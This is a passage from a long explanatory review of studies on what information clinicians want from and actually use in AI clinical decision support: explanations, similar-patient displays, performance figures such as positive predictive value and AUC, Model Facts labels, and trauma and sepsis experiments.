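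The explanation clinicians liked most has a serious weakness, because GPT-4 was explaining a prediction that another model had made. It received the note and the prediction, then wrote reasons that sounded right to clinicians. Those reasons may be good arguments about the patient without accurately describing how the other model reached its answer. Hou and Wang included the attention highlights partly because they came from the prediction model itself, but clinicians liked them least. The clinicians could not tell whether the highlights were a poor guide to the model or the model relied on odd words.

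Researchers can also make explanations more plausible by hiding what the model did. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025) showed eight physicians explanations for diagnoses of patients who had lost consciousness. The simplest kind named two findings that supported the diagnosis. The researchers used LIME to pick the two most influential findings, but replaced any that medical experts hadn't listed as relevant with less influential ones from the experts' list. Physicians therefore couldn't use these explanations to find out whether the model had relied on something irrelevant, which is one of the main reasons to ask for an explanation.

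The physicians rated these simple explanations as more plausible than those describing what would have changed the diagnosis or why other diagnoses were unlikely, but most would not have used any of them to explain a case to a colleague. They said they had no information about how reliable the explanations were or how uncertain the prediction was. Their own explanations often described the case as typical of a diagnosis or ruled out other diagnoses.

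### How to choose similar patients

Doctors often reason from past cases, so similar patients should be a natural form of evidence, but their value depends on which patients the software leaves out. Hou and Wang's software retrieved only patients whose outcome matched the prediction, so its examples could illustrate the prediction but not provide evidence against it. If the model predicted death, the clinician saw three similar patients who had all died, even if most patients with similar notes had survived.

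The sepsis displays that Sivaraman and colleagues built for *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* avoid this problem by drawing on the 100 most similar patients, whatever their outcomes, so a physician can learn that 30 died and 70 lived. Physicians in the study said that for complex cases they wanted concrete statistics about relevant patients, which one called "true data". One physician found the figures useful because "there's no study on that".

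As with the sepsis recommendations, though, patients may have done better on a treatment only because they were less ill to begin with.

### Eight kinds of information in sepsis care

Before testing these displays, Sivaraman and colleagues followed six intensive care teams on morning rounds in four hospitals and interviewed some of the clinicians. The teams had rules for the first treatment of suspected sepsis. They were less sure about later decisions, such as how much fluid to give or which treatment to withdraw first, and doctors varied in how they handled these.

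In the think-aloud sessions that followed, each of the 25 physicians had an AI display for three of four patients. The displays combined eight kinds of information.

| Kind of information | How it affected the physicians' reasoning |
|---|---|
| Features the patient shared with similar patients | No visible effect |
| Features that were unusual for such patients | Made physicians look again at conflicting evidence |
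| Risk score | Made them more confident if very high or low, and more inclined to gather information if moderate |
| Difference in risk between treatment plans | Helped them choose between plans they were already considering |
| How often other doctors took an action | Reassured them if common, and made them doubt their plan if rare |
| Whether most doctors chose the same plan | Settled some close decisions, or showed that there was no single right answer |
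| Mention of a possible plan | Made them consider it |
| Recommended plan | Led them to accept it, adapt it, or find reasons to reject it |

Mentioning a treatment seemed to make physicians much more likely to consider it. One patient, Richard, had received a lot of fluid and needed more and more oxygen. Every AI display for him mentioned diuretics, and 12 of the 19 physicians who saw one considered giving them, compared with one of the six who had no AI. With groups this small, the difference could be due to chance. Nine of the 12 went on to prescribe diuretics. One physician said they wouldn't necessarily have thought of diuretics unless Richard's breathing got worse.

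The unusual features had a different effect. For a patient called Deborah, the display flagged a history of heart valve disease, a reason to limit fluid, but a recent heart scan in her case notes showed no valve disease. Four of the five physicians who saw the flag looked for more evidence, decided that the old problem had resolved, and concluded that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six physicians without AI gave her more than a liter. The outdated input made physicians more willing to give fluid because they could check it against the rest of her record.

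The features that Deborah shared with other patients apparently made no difference. That makes sense if experienced clinicians already know what a typical patient looks like and want help noticing what doesn't fit. One clinician on the rounds wanted a tool that would prompt clinicians to "take a step back and pause." But physicians preferred to form their own impression before seeing such a flag, and some would want it only if the patient failed to improve.

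Figures on what other doctors did could be persuasive. After selecting a plan, one physician said, "Interesting... pretty much nobody did that," and then looked for another way to deal with the extra fluid. In another case, several physicians were choosing between fluid and vasopressors, and all who saw that most doctors had avoided vasopressors gave fluid. A display showing no difference between the options could also reassure physicians, since it suggested that either choice was acceptable.

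Nobody established whether Deborah should have received the extra fluid or Richard the diuretics. Most displays also combined several kinds of information, so the table shows what physicians responded to as they spoke but can't isolate the effect of each kind.

### Explanations and trust

When asked, physicians tend to favor explanations. In a 2020 survey by Diprose and colleagues, 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, according to *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*. Diprose and colleagues didn't ask whether the physicians would accept lower accuracy in exchange. They described an imaginary calculator for the risk of a blood clot in the lungs and used what physicians said they would do as a stand-in for trust, according to *I don’t think people are ready to trust these algorithms*.

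*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested how explanations affected the decisions clinicians made about written cases. The participants were 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They decided on each case, saw the AI's advice, and decided again. The advice was shown alone, with a SHAP chart, or with the chart and a written clinical interpretation.

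Clinicians accepted the advice most when it came with the clinical interpretation. Senior doctors on the faculty moved 34% of the way from their first answer to the AI's when they saw only the result, 57% with the chart, and 73% with the chart and interpretation. Usability scores rose too, from 60 out of 100 to 69 and then 73. Among clinicians in surgical departments, however, trust rose at each step, but how far they moved towards the advice did not differ significantly. The groups were small, but this is a reason for caution about using trust scores to predict what doctors will do.

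The clinicians who got the words also got the chart, so the result doesn't show that words work better than charts. Some separate evidence that people prefer text comes from *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024), which tested medical students and members of the public. Participants at first seemed to understand and trust another method more than SHAP, but when the researchers separated the method from its presentation, most of the advantage appeared to come from a preference for text.

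Explanations don't reliably increase trust or acceptance, and an increase is good only if the advice is right. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs for a series of patients. AI suggestions strongly influenced the doses, but also showing the importance of each input did not increase that influence. There was no link between how useful doctors said the explanations were and whether the explanations changed their prescriptions. A later eye-tracking experiment, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), likewise found no link between rated usefulness and attention.

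Clinicians may trust a tool less even when it helps them. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* compared AI displays with the Centor Score, an established checklist for strep throat. AI support improved accuracy, but clinicians reported less trust when the display included feature contributions than when it showed the Centor Score (an average of 4.62 versus 4.95). Showing similar examples did not significantly change trust. Doctors who see how a model works may well find more to question in it, and a hospital that chose its display by trust ratings would count those doubts against the explanation.

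### Explanations and accuracy

If explanations help clinicians judge advice, they should be most useful when the advice is wrong. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomized experiment, published in 2023, in which they deliberately biased some of the AI models. Hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states used written cases to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. The Hospitalist, a medical magazine, reports that 226 of them saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions without them.

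Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that ordinary predictions with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points compared with no AI. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not undo the loss. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes some explanations that should have alerted clinicians to the bias, because they showed that the models relied on irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians may not have understood these explanations, or may not have realized that they were a reason to reject the predictions.

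Written explanations can be harder to resist. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, gave 257 Chinese medical students 15 prescribing questions each, with advice from GPT-4o that was right about 73% of the time. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. The average effect was therefore

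0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 ≈ 3.3 points

in favor of explanations. If the two effects stayed the same size, explanations would raise average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than 44% of the time. That doesn't settle whether to show them, because one wrong prescription may do much more harm than one extra right one does good.

Khanna and colleagues think the problem is that a language model writes equally fluent reasons for right and wrong answers, and people treat a good explanation as a sign of a good answer. Showing probabilities did not help. When the advice was wrong, students did 6.6 points worse with explanations if the AI gave probabilities for its top two choices, and 3.1 points worse if it gave a single answer.

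Qualified doctors may be less easily persuaded. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin conditions from photographs. They randomly assigned each physician to see the AI's prediction alone or with one kind of explanation: a heat map of the important areas, similar images, or an explanation by a language model. The AI was right in about 79% of cases.

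Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. AI support raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average, and explanations brought no detectable further gain over the prediction alone. The increase was largest with the prediction alone (25.8 points) and smallest with the written explanation (17.7 points), but a difference that size could easily be due to chance. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports the same ordering from the version of the study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026.

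Heat maps and written explanations made physicians significantly more confident, but the other two formats didn't. With written explanations, physicians' confidence also matched their accuracy better than it did without AI. This could be valuable because doctors who know when they are unsure can ask a dermatologist.

Xu and colleagues also found that wrong predictions barely reduced the physicians' accuracy, and concluded that the physicians' training protected them. This is less reassuring because their accuracy was low to begin with, and physicians who would have gotten a case wrong anyway can't lose accuracy by following the AI to a different wrong answer. Medical students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, which is better evidence that training helps.

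Step-by-step reasoning produced the most encouraging result for explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with scans. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or a single diagnosis with detailed, step-by-step reasoning.

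| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% for the first on the list | +2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

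Spitzer and colleagues say step-by-step reasoning succeeded because it helped radiologists spot the AI's mistakes. The last column supports this only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list of five. Radiologists who saw detailed reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw hardly any reasoning, but were somewhat more likely to follow correct advice.

Some of the benefit may also have come from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made its answers more accurate. The advantage over the brief format remained after the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right. It was no longer significant when they included only cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, but this excluded many of the cases where AI support made the most difference.

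Like the doctors who tried the three forms of sepsis advice, radiologists rated the formats about equally, even though their accuracy differed.

The timing of an explanation may matter as well as its form. Xu and colleagues had some physicians diagnose each photograph before seeing the AI's answer and showed others the answer first. Final accuracy was about the same. Among physicians given written explanations, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 points higher when they saw the AI's answer first, but with roughly 19 physicians in each group, that is a difference of only three or four people. Asking doctors to commit to a diagnosis first is a sensible precaution when they have time, though a team treating a bleeding child may not. The sepsis physicians who wanted to form their own impression would probably welcome the extra step.

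## Training data and performance figures

Explanations often failed to help clinicians notice when an AI tool was wrong, but clinicians can also judge a tool by information about how it was developed and how well it performs. Few of the surveyed trauma physicians selected either kind of information. Development details can still help clinicians judge whether a patient resembles those the model was trained on, and performance figures can help them judge how far to trust an alarm.

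### Does this patient resemble the training patients?

Suppose the developers of the transfusion tool left children with hemophilia, whose blood doesn't clot normally, out of the training data. If a boy with hemophilia arrives after a fall, a physician who knows about the exclusion has good reason to discount the tool's estimate, but a physician who doesn't know sees only an ordinary-looking percentage. Knowing the number of training patients wouldn't help, because a model trained on 100,000 children without hemophilia has learned nothing about the condition.

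The model's purpose matters too. *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of INFLUENCE, a tool that estimates the risk of breast cancer returning in patients who have completed curative treatment. It led to inadequate recommendations when people used it to help choose the initial treatment, a stage of care it was not designed for.

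Even a patient who closely resembles the training patients can get a misleading estimate. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia that rated patients with asthma as lower risk because hospitals had sent them to intensive care and treated them more aggressively. A doctor who used the model to decide who could safely go home might have undertreated these patients. The doctor needed to know how hospitals had treated the asthma patients in the training data, and would only have been reassured to learn that there were many of them.

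### How far to trust an alarm

Performance figures are easier to misread. Two of the most common are *sensitivity*, the share of patients with a condition whom the tool flags, and *specificity*, the share of patients without it whom the tool does not flag. Suppose a tool has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The table shows the results when two hospital departments each use it on 1,000 patients.

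| | Department A: 20% have the condition | Department B: 2% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 160 | 16 |
| Patients without the condition | 800 | 980 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 160 of 240 (67%) | 16 of 114 (14%) |
| Missed cases among patients with no alarm | 40 of 760 (5%) | 4 of 886 (0.5%) |

The share of alarms that are correct is the *positive predictive value*. In general, it equals

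(sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

where prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition. A doctor in department A can expect two out of three alarms to be correct, but a doctor in department B can expect only one in seven. The absence of an alarm is more reassuring in department B.

Developers often report the AUC instead, which is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Because the calculation always compares one patient of each kind, it makes no difference how many of each a department has. For a tool that gives only a yes or no, with ties counted as half, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity:

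(0.80 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.85

The tool has the same AUC in both departments, but its alarms are nearly five times as likely to be correct in department A as in department B.

The AUC also does not show the balance between missed cases and false alarms. Another tool with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% would have the same AUC of 0.85. In department B it would catch two more patients with the condition but raise 196 false alarms instead of 98, and only 8% of its alarms would be correct. Sendak and colleagues conclude that the AUC does not help a clinician decide how to respond to an alert.

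Breast cancer screening shows how much prevalence can matter. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* tested a commercial AI tool on the mammograms of 220 women, 95 of whom had cancer. The AI read each mammogram first, with a sensitivity of 85.2% and a specificity of 79.5%, and a radiologist then made the final decision. The researchers estimated that if only 0.6% of the women had cancer, as in a screening population, 2.7% of those called back for more tests would have it. The figure was 3.0% when a human read first, so it was low mostly because cancer is rare in screening, not because of the AI.

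My example of the two departments would be too simple if it suggested that sensitivity and specificity never change.

Performance figures vary between hospitals. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a 2026 framework, warns that a model's accuracy can drop substantially when it is used on patients who differ from those in its training data. This is one reason for clinicians to want figures from their own hospital. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a review of interview studies, reports that clinicians stressed the importance of local validation, and that validation mattered more than explainability to some participants.

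A model's measured performance also depends on when its predictions are made. HealthITAnalytics, a trade publication, describes an evaluation of a sepsis model from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records. The model's AUC was 0.62 when the researchers included some predictions made after clinicians had recognized sepsis, and 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they excluded those predictions. A model can do well late in the process by picking up signs that staff already suspect sepsis, such as an order for a blood culture, but an alarm at that point gives them little new information.

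### Putting the facts on a label

In 2019, researchers proposed Model Cards, one- or two-page records of a model's training data, intended uses and performance. They intended the cards mainly for other developers. The best-known version for clinicians is the Model Facts label, which Sendak and colleagues at Duke University published in March 2020.

The idea came from a discussion about how to use a model that predicted, on admission, whether a patient would die in the hospital. The team that built it wanted doctors to use it to start earlier conversations about the goals of treatment and palliative care. Somebody asked whether it could also help decide who should go to intensive care. The team remembered the pneumonia model and realized that this new use might harm patients in ways that nobody would notice at first.

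The label fits on one page and imitates the product information for food, drugs and medical devices. It gives the model's name, location and version, followed by a summary, an account of how the model calculates its score, test results, directions for use, and warnings. The published example was for Sepsis Watch, Duke's own sepsis model, according to Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*. It warns clinicians not to use the model:

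- in settings where nobody has evaluated it
- after a patient's first episode of sepsis has developed
- in an intensive care unit without further evaluation
- to assign treatment automatically

With warnings like these, clinicians such as intensive care doctors don't have to read about the training patients and work out whether the model applies, because somebody with more time has already done so.

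Sendak and colleagues also want each hospital that adopts a model to produce a new label with local results. This would help with the two-department problem, as long as the label gives the positive predictive value for where the doctor works. The Duke team has since added fields to the label to match a US disclosure rule.

Newer labels include other kinds of evidence. *Facts label for transparent communication of AI Risks in mental health technology* proposes that developers describe the research behind a product or state that there is none. For sepsis tools, the Coalition for Health AI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* suggests a risk ratio that compares how often a bad outcome occurs with and without the tool. This ratio is closer to what a doctor wants to know than an AUC is, because a model can rank patients well without improving anyone's care. Intensive care doctors seem to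 care how researchers obtain such evidence. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, they rated the importance of randomized trials at 3.33 out of 5 and that of observational evidence at 3.01.

### What Dutch clinicians and AI experts wanted

Mingels and colleagues interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands between August and November 2024. The clinicians worked in internal medicine, oncology, gastroenterology, cardiology and radiology, all at academic or specialized centers. The experts had developed AI for health care or helped hospitals introduce it. The interviewer first asked what information clinicians should receive, then showed everyone the same model described in a Model Card, a Model Facts label and the TRIPOD-AI checklist, which researchers use when they publish prediction models.

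Most participants wanted clinicians to be able to compare their own patients with those in the training data. They asked where the data came from, how many patients it covered, and whom the developers had excluded. One clinician worried about forgetting exclusions, such as pregnancy or obesity, in everyday practice. Another wanted to use the number of patients to estimate how good the model was, though a large dataset doesn't guarantee a good model.

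Participants made some of these requests only after seeing the examples. The TRIPOD-AI document had a section on class imbalance, which arises when some groups in the data greatly outnumber others. After reading it, clinicians called this information very important but found the wording overwhelming and too technical. The AI experts had brought up class imbalance before seeing the document. When asked what they need, clinicians may therefore leave out an item because they don't know it exists.

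The clinicians wanted performance measures tied to the decisions they make. They generally said they were familiar with the usual statistics, but one had to reason them out each time and said, "I can't immediately say whether it's good or not". Another pointed out that a model with an AUC of 0.88 can still be poor if its balance of sensitivity and specificity doesn't suit the clinical question. Clinicians and experts suggested talking about false positives and false negatives instead. Clinicians also wanted to know when a result was good enough to base a treatment decision on, which requires a judgment about benefits and harms as well as statistics.

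Participants agreed that warnings should be specific, but not on how strictly software should enforce them. AI experts thought it would be safest to block predictions for patients outside the model's intended group, but some clinicians wanted to decide that for themselves. One noted that some 72-year-olds are fitter than some people in their sixties, so a strict age limit could exclude suitable patients. Clinicians also disagreed about pop-up warnings, since busy staff may dismiss them unread.

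Of the three formats, participants liked the first page of Model Facts most and the Model Card least. However, Model Facts lacked several details that participants wanted and TRIPOD-AI included, such as the number of training patients and the exclusion criteria. One clinician preferred TRIPOD-AI for background and Model Facts for applying a model in the clinic. Participants therefore suggested layering the information, with a short summary inside the software and more detail for anyone who wanted it.

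The clinicians asked for more information than most of the trauma physicians did, but many said that they or their colleagues wouldn't have time to read about a model. One expected few people to look at the references, because "people don't have endless time".

The comparison between formats is fairly weak evidence. Everyone saw the examples in the same order, so earlier ones may have affected opinions of later ones. The formats also differed in layout. One used bullet points, another running text and the third a table, so it is hard to tell whether people preferred the content or the presentation.

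Mingels and colleagues recruited participants through professional contacts, LinkedIn and referrals, and acknowledge that volunteers are often more interested in a topic than their peers. Of the 26 clinicians they invited, eight declined for lack of time and ten gave no reason. Clinicians too busy for a half-hour interview are probably also less likely to read a label, so the interviews may overstate how much detail clinicians want.

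### Can clinicians understand a label?

Sendak and colleagues modeled their label partly on "Drug Facts" boxes, which summarize a medicine's benefits and risks. Several randomized trials have tested those boxes. Sendak and colleagues said in 2020 that their own label still needed rigorous testing, and Mingels and colleagues wrote in 2026 that it had not yet been tested thoroughly.

One small study suggests that model documentation can be hard to understand. Frey and colleagues (2025), cited by Mingels and colleagues, gave 24 people at a workshop the documentation for a sepsis prediction model. On average, the participants understood 65% of it. They struggled with technical jargon, unexplained abbreviations and dense data. The parts they didn't understand included the table of performance and validation results, which is meant to help people judge the model. The participants came from several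 professions, so the result doesn't show how well doctors in particular would do.

*Differences in technical and clinical perspectives on AI validation in cancer imaging* (2025) reports a survey of 19 clinicians, 80% of whom said they didn't know how to analyze a model's errors. The clinicians still ranked large datasets for training and validation just behind explainability as a reason to trust a model. Finding out which patients a model gets wrong takes more skill than recognizing that a dataset is large.

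Better design may make performance figures easier to understand. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) describes a study in which researchers redesigned the confusion matrix, a table that counts a model's correct and incorrect predictions. People without technical training understood it significantly better when the researchers put the terms into context and used flow charts to show the reading order. Clinicians might benefit too, but they already know some of the terms and have different gaps in their knowledge.

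### Do accuracy figures change decisions?

Clinicians who understand a figure may still not use it well. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, tested this with 372 Danish primary care physicians. Each physician read six written cases of patients who might have a urinary tract infection, estimated the chance of a bacterial infection, saw a positive or negative result, and estimated again. The researchers randomly assigned physicians to receive the result from an AI tool or from a urine dipstick, a quick and familiar test, and told both groups that the sensitivity was 80% and the specificity 60%.

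With these figures, a positive result should multiply the odds of infection by 0.80/(1 − 0.60), or 2, and a negative result by (1 − 0.80)/0.60, or one third. A negative result is therefore more informative. For a patient who starts with a 50% chance of infection, the table applies the researchers' estimates of how strongly physicians responded.

| | After a positive result | After a negative result |
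|---|---|---|
| Correct estimate | 67% | 25% |
| Average physician with the dipstick | 68% | 23% |
| Average physician with the AI tool | 65% | 35% |

Physicians who saw the dipstick result came close to the correct estimates. Those who saw the AI result reacted too weakly when it was negative, although they had the same accuracy figures. Huang and colleagues think this is because doctors are taught that a negative dipstick helps rule out an infection but had no such rule for the AI. Physicians were also 15 percentage points less likely to withdraw a planned antibiotic when a negative result came from the AI rather than the dipstick.

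Part of the difference came from physicians who largely ignored the AI. About 34% of those who saw its output barely changed their estimates in most cases, compared with 7% of those who saw the dipstick. Some of them wrote that they didn't trust the tool or couldn't tell how it worked. Physicians who used it were more likely to mention its accuracy or the extra data it drew on, but even they gave too little weight to negative results.

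The stated accuracy did have some influence. In three later cases, physicians saw an AI result and a dipstick result together. Positive results changed their estimates more when the AI's stated sensitivity and specificity were 90% and 70% than when they were 80% and 60%. The group given the higher AI figures was also given higher figures for the dipstick, so the AI's figures may not account for the whole difference. Since every physician received accuracy figures, the experiment can't show how they would have responded without them.

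Using the same cases, the researchers told some physicians that the AI had already taken the dipstick result into account, and others that it had not. Seeing the result separately adds little when the AI has already used it, so the first group should have changed their estimates less. The researchers calculated that their average change should have been about seven percentage points smaller. It was almost the same in both groups, even though a reminder appeared with every case, so physicians in the first group apparently counted the dipstick result twice.

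### Do training-data details change trust?

There is less evidence about training data. *EXMOS* (2024) describes an experiment in which 70 health workers, mostly young and with a background in nursing or similar work, used a model that predicts diabetes. One group saw a dashboard about the training data and its flaws, another saw which inputs mattered most to the model, and the third saw both. The groups didn't differ significantly in how much they trusted the model or how well they understood it. Every group saw at least one kind of information, so all three dashboards could have helped equally or not at all.

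The health workers could also change the training data and retrain the model. Those who saw both kinds of information improved the model's accuracy the most but found the task more demanding. This result is useful for people who help build models, but doctors treating patients have no opportunity to retrain them. In separate interviews with 30 health workers, 19 said openness about flaws in the data was important for understanding and trust. Thirteen said such flaws mattered a great deal to medical researchers but less to people providing care.

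Patients may respond more strongly than clinicians to information about training data. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents preferred AI trained on data representative of the US population to AI whose training data was not described. But telling them that an AI was trained on disproportionately White, male and wealthy patients did not make them like it less than telling them nothing about its training data.

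The trauma experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues can't show whether model details would have helped, because the researchers deliberately withheld them. To avoid biasing participants' decisions, they told them that the system could make mistakes, but not that its recommendations were right 75% of the time. Participants had to judge its reliability from the cases themselves.

Clinicians may learn things from using a tool that they don't learn from a printed performance figure. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, lists feedback on a system's performance among the factors that help clinicians match their trust to its competence. Huang and colleagues also cite early evidence that radiologists who received feedback over time became more productive at reading lung scans and rejected the AI's information less often, although some still rejected it.

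## What clinicians ask for and what they use

Most of the surveyed trauma physicians wanted recommendations on the screen, and few wanted details about the model. Mastrianni and colleagues then designed two displays and tested them on a larger group of clinicians. The results can be used to compare what trauma doctors ask for with what they do when the information appears.

### The trauma experiment

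The 35 participants came from six US hospital systems. Twenty worked in surgery (16 of them residents), ten in emergency medicine and five in critical care. Each watched 12 online videos based on injured children whom Children's National had treated. In each video, a narrator gave the ambulance crew's report and then the examination findings, much as a team leader at the foot of the bed would hear them. The narration lasted about a minute and a half, and participants had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion, brain surgery or any of three other procedures. The AI advised only on transfusion and brain surgery, so the researchers analyzed only those two decisions.

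For three of the children, participants had no AI support. For another three, an information synthesis display listed each finding as the narrator announced it and marked the abnormal ones. For the remaining six, the same display also gave a risk prediction and a recommendation for each of the two decisions after the narrator had finished. The researchers simulated the AI so that each participant would get nine correct recommendations and three wrong ones. The wrong ones all concerned borderline decisions, where a real model could plausibly make a mistake.

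One participant had trouble with the videos, so the researchers left out that person's decisions. The other 34 made two decisions about each of 12 children, for a total of 816.

| Display | Correct answers, if final before the narration ended | Correct answers, if final afterwards | Odds ratio against no AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 55% | – |
| Information synthesis | 55% | 65% | 1.26 (0.79 to 1.98) |
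| Synthesis and recommendations | 64% | 68% | 1.80 (1.21 to 2.70) |

Participants were significantly more likely to decide correctly with synthesis and recommendations than with no AI (p = 0.01). The advantage was larger in borderline decisions (odds ratio 2.23). Neither display slowed participants down.

Synthesis alone brought no significant improvement. The two displays did not differ significantly from each other (odds ratio 1.44, p = 0.15), so the experiment doesn't establish that the recommendations made the difference. It also doesn't show that synthesis is useless, because participants made only 204 decisions with synthesis alone, and the confidence interval ranges from some harm to nearly double the odds of a correct decision.

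### Recommendations that came too late

Participants often decided early. In about half of the decisions, they gave a first answer after hearing the ambulance report and the first hospital vital signs, but before the examination findings. They later changed only 89 of their 816 first answers, so many had finished a child's case before the AI gave its advice.

| What happened | Correct recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
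|---|---|---|
| Participant answered and moved on before it appeared | 103 | 31 |
| Recommendation appeared, final answer correct | 132 | 36 |
| Recommendation appeared, final answer wrong | 69 | 34 |
| Recommendation appeared, no answer in time | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 306 | 102 |

In 134 of the 408 decisions with a recommendation, or about a third, the participant never saw it. In 132 decisions, participants saw a correct recommendation and answered correctly. They had already chosen the right answer and kept it in 88 of these, switched from a wrong answer to the right one in 15, and gave a first answer only after seeing the recommendation in the other 29. Correct advice could therefore have supplied at most 44 of the correct answers. Wrong advice seems to have done little harm, since only two participants' answers changed from right to wrong after it appeared.

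The early answers raise another doubt about how much the recommendations helped. The two AI displays were identical until the narrator finished, yet answers that were final by then were correct 64% of the time with the display that would later show a recommendation and 55% of the time with the other. The recommendations couldn't have improved these answers, because participants hadn't seen them yet. Part of the gap arises because the early answers exclude mistakes that participants corrected after seeing the recommendation, but there were only 16 of these, too few to explain all nine points. Chance may account for the rest. Either way, some of the advantage of the display with recommendations probably didn't come from the recommendations.

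Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that conflicting recommendations helped by making participants stop and check their reasoning, which several participants described doing. This would also fit the finding that participants' accuracy did not detectably depend on whether the recommendation was correct (p = 0.47). But that comparison includes the third of decisions in which participants did not see the recommendation, which would make any difference look smaller. Because so few answers changed, the benefit of stopping to think was probably modest.

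Following every recommendation would have given the right answer 75% of the time, more often than participants managed with the same display. The researchers didn't tell participants this figure, which might have given them more reason to wait for the advice.

Recommendations shown earlier would reach more doctors, but the software would have less information to base them on. The researchers suggest that, at this earlier stage, the display could show the team how likely a missing piece of information, such as a brain scan, is to change the recommendation, and how long it would take to get.

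### Wanting a recommendation and using one

After the last video, 18 of the 35 participants said they had considered the recommendations, and 12 said they had ignored them. Recommendations were more popular in the survey, where 89% selected them. Participants preferred the display with recommendations to no AI, but their rankings showed no significant preference between the two AI displays.

Some of those who ignored the advice thought it lacked nuance. Others distrusted it partly because they knew nothing about the system's training. One senior surgeon asked, "How is the AI engine trained? Whose recommendations is it using?" The surgeon trusted colleagues because their training was known, but had no such reason to trust the AI. The surgical resident who expected to be afraid to contradict the system also said, "I have no idea how accurate it is". These participants wanted the two kinds of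 information that only 16% of the surveyed physicians had selected.

These results don't show that anyone changed their mind. Most of the survey respondents were senior emergency physicians at one hospital. No surgical residents answered the survey, but they made up nearly half of the participants in the experiment. Both studies were anonymous, so nobody can compare a person's wishes with their decisions. The situations also differed. A doctor filling in a questionnaire about their own hospital may assume that somebody there will check the AI before anyone uses it. A participant in an online experiment has no such assurance, and may notice that the information is missing only when a recommendation looks wrong.

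Participants worried less about the information synthesis, which one participant called "pretty objective". Doctors who see the synthesis as objective may be less likely to notice when it highlights the wrong finding.

### Scores that clinicians overlook

Clinicians may want to know how a score works and still not use it. *Clinician perspectives on how situational context and augmented intelligence design features impact* (2024) reports interviews with 12 clinicians who reviewed sepsis cases in a simulated health record. The record included an early warning score, which estimates a patient's risk of getting worse. At first, none of the clinicians mentioned the score. They assessed the patients from the clinical data and discussed the score in later cases only after the interviewer had asked about it.

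Clinicians were unsure how to interpret the score or what to do about it, and wanted to know what went into it and how well researchers had validated it. But they said they acted on clinical judgment rather than the score. They thought the score would be most useful in a list of many patients, where it could help them decide whom to see first.

These clinicians asked for model-level information about a score they had initially ignored. They may have ignored it because they didn't understand it, in which case the information could help. Or they may have already had all the clinical data they needed, in which case it probably wouldn't. The interviews don't show which explanation is right. The clinicians were also working with a simulated record rather than on a crowded ward, where a score for sorting patients would be most useful.

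Parsons, Zuiderwijk-van Eijk and colleagues (2025) found similar attitudes across a wider range of tools in *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems*, a review of 21 interview studies of clinicians who had tried AI tools. The review includes the early warning score interviews, so it doesn't independently confirm their results. Only eight of the 21 studies covered tools in clinical use, and the others used prototypes or written cases.

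In most of the studies, clinicians wanted published trials showing that the tool worked, or valued the endorsement of colleagues. But when they described using a tool, they were more concerned with its guidance on what to do. An emergency physician said that most colleagues ignored their hospital's sepsis score because "it has not proved helpful to what we do next". An Austrian hospital introduced a tool that gave each patient's risk of delirium as a percentage, but soon replaced the percentages with three visual risk categories, which staff found easier to act on.

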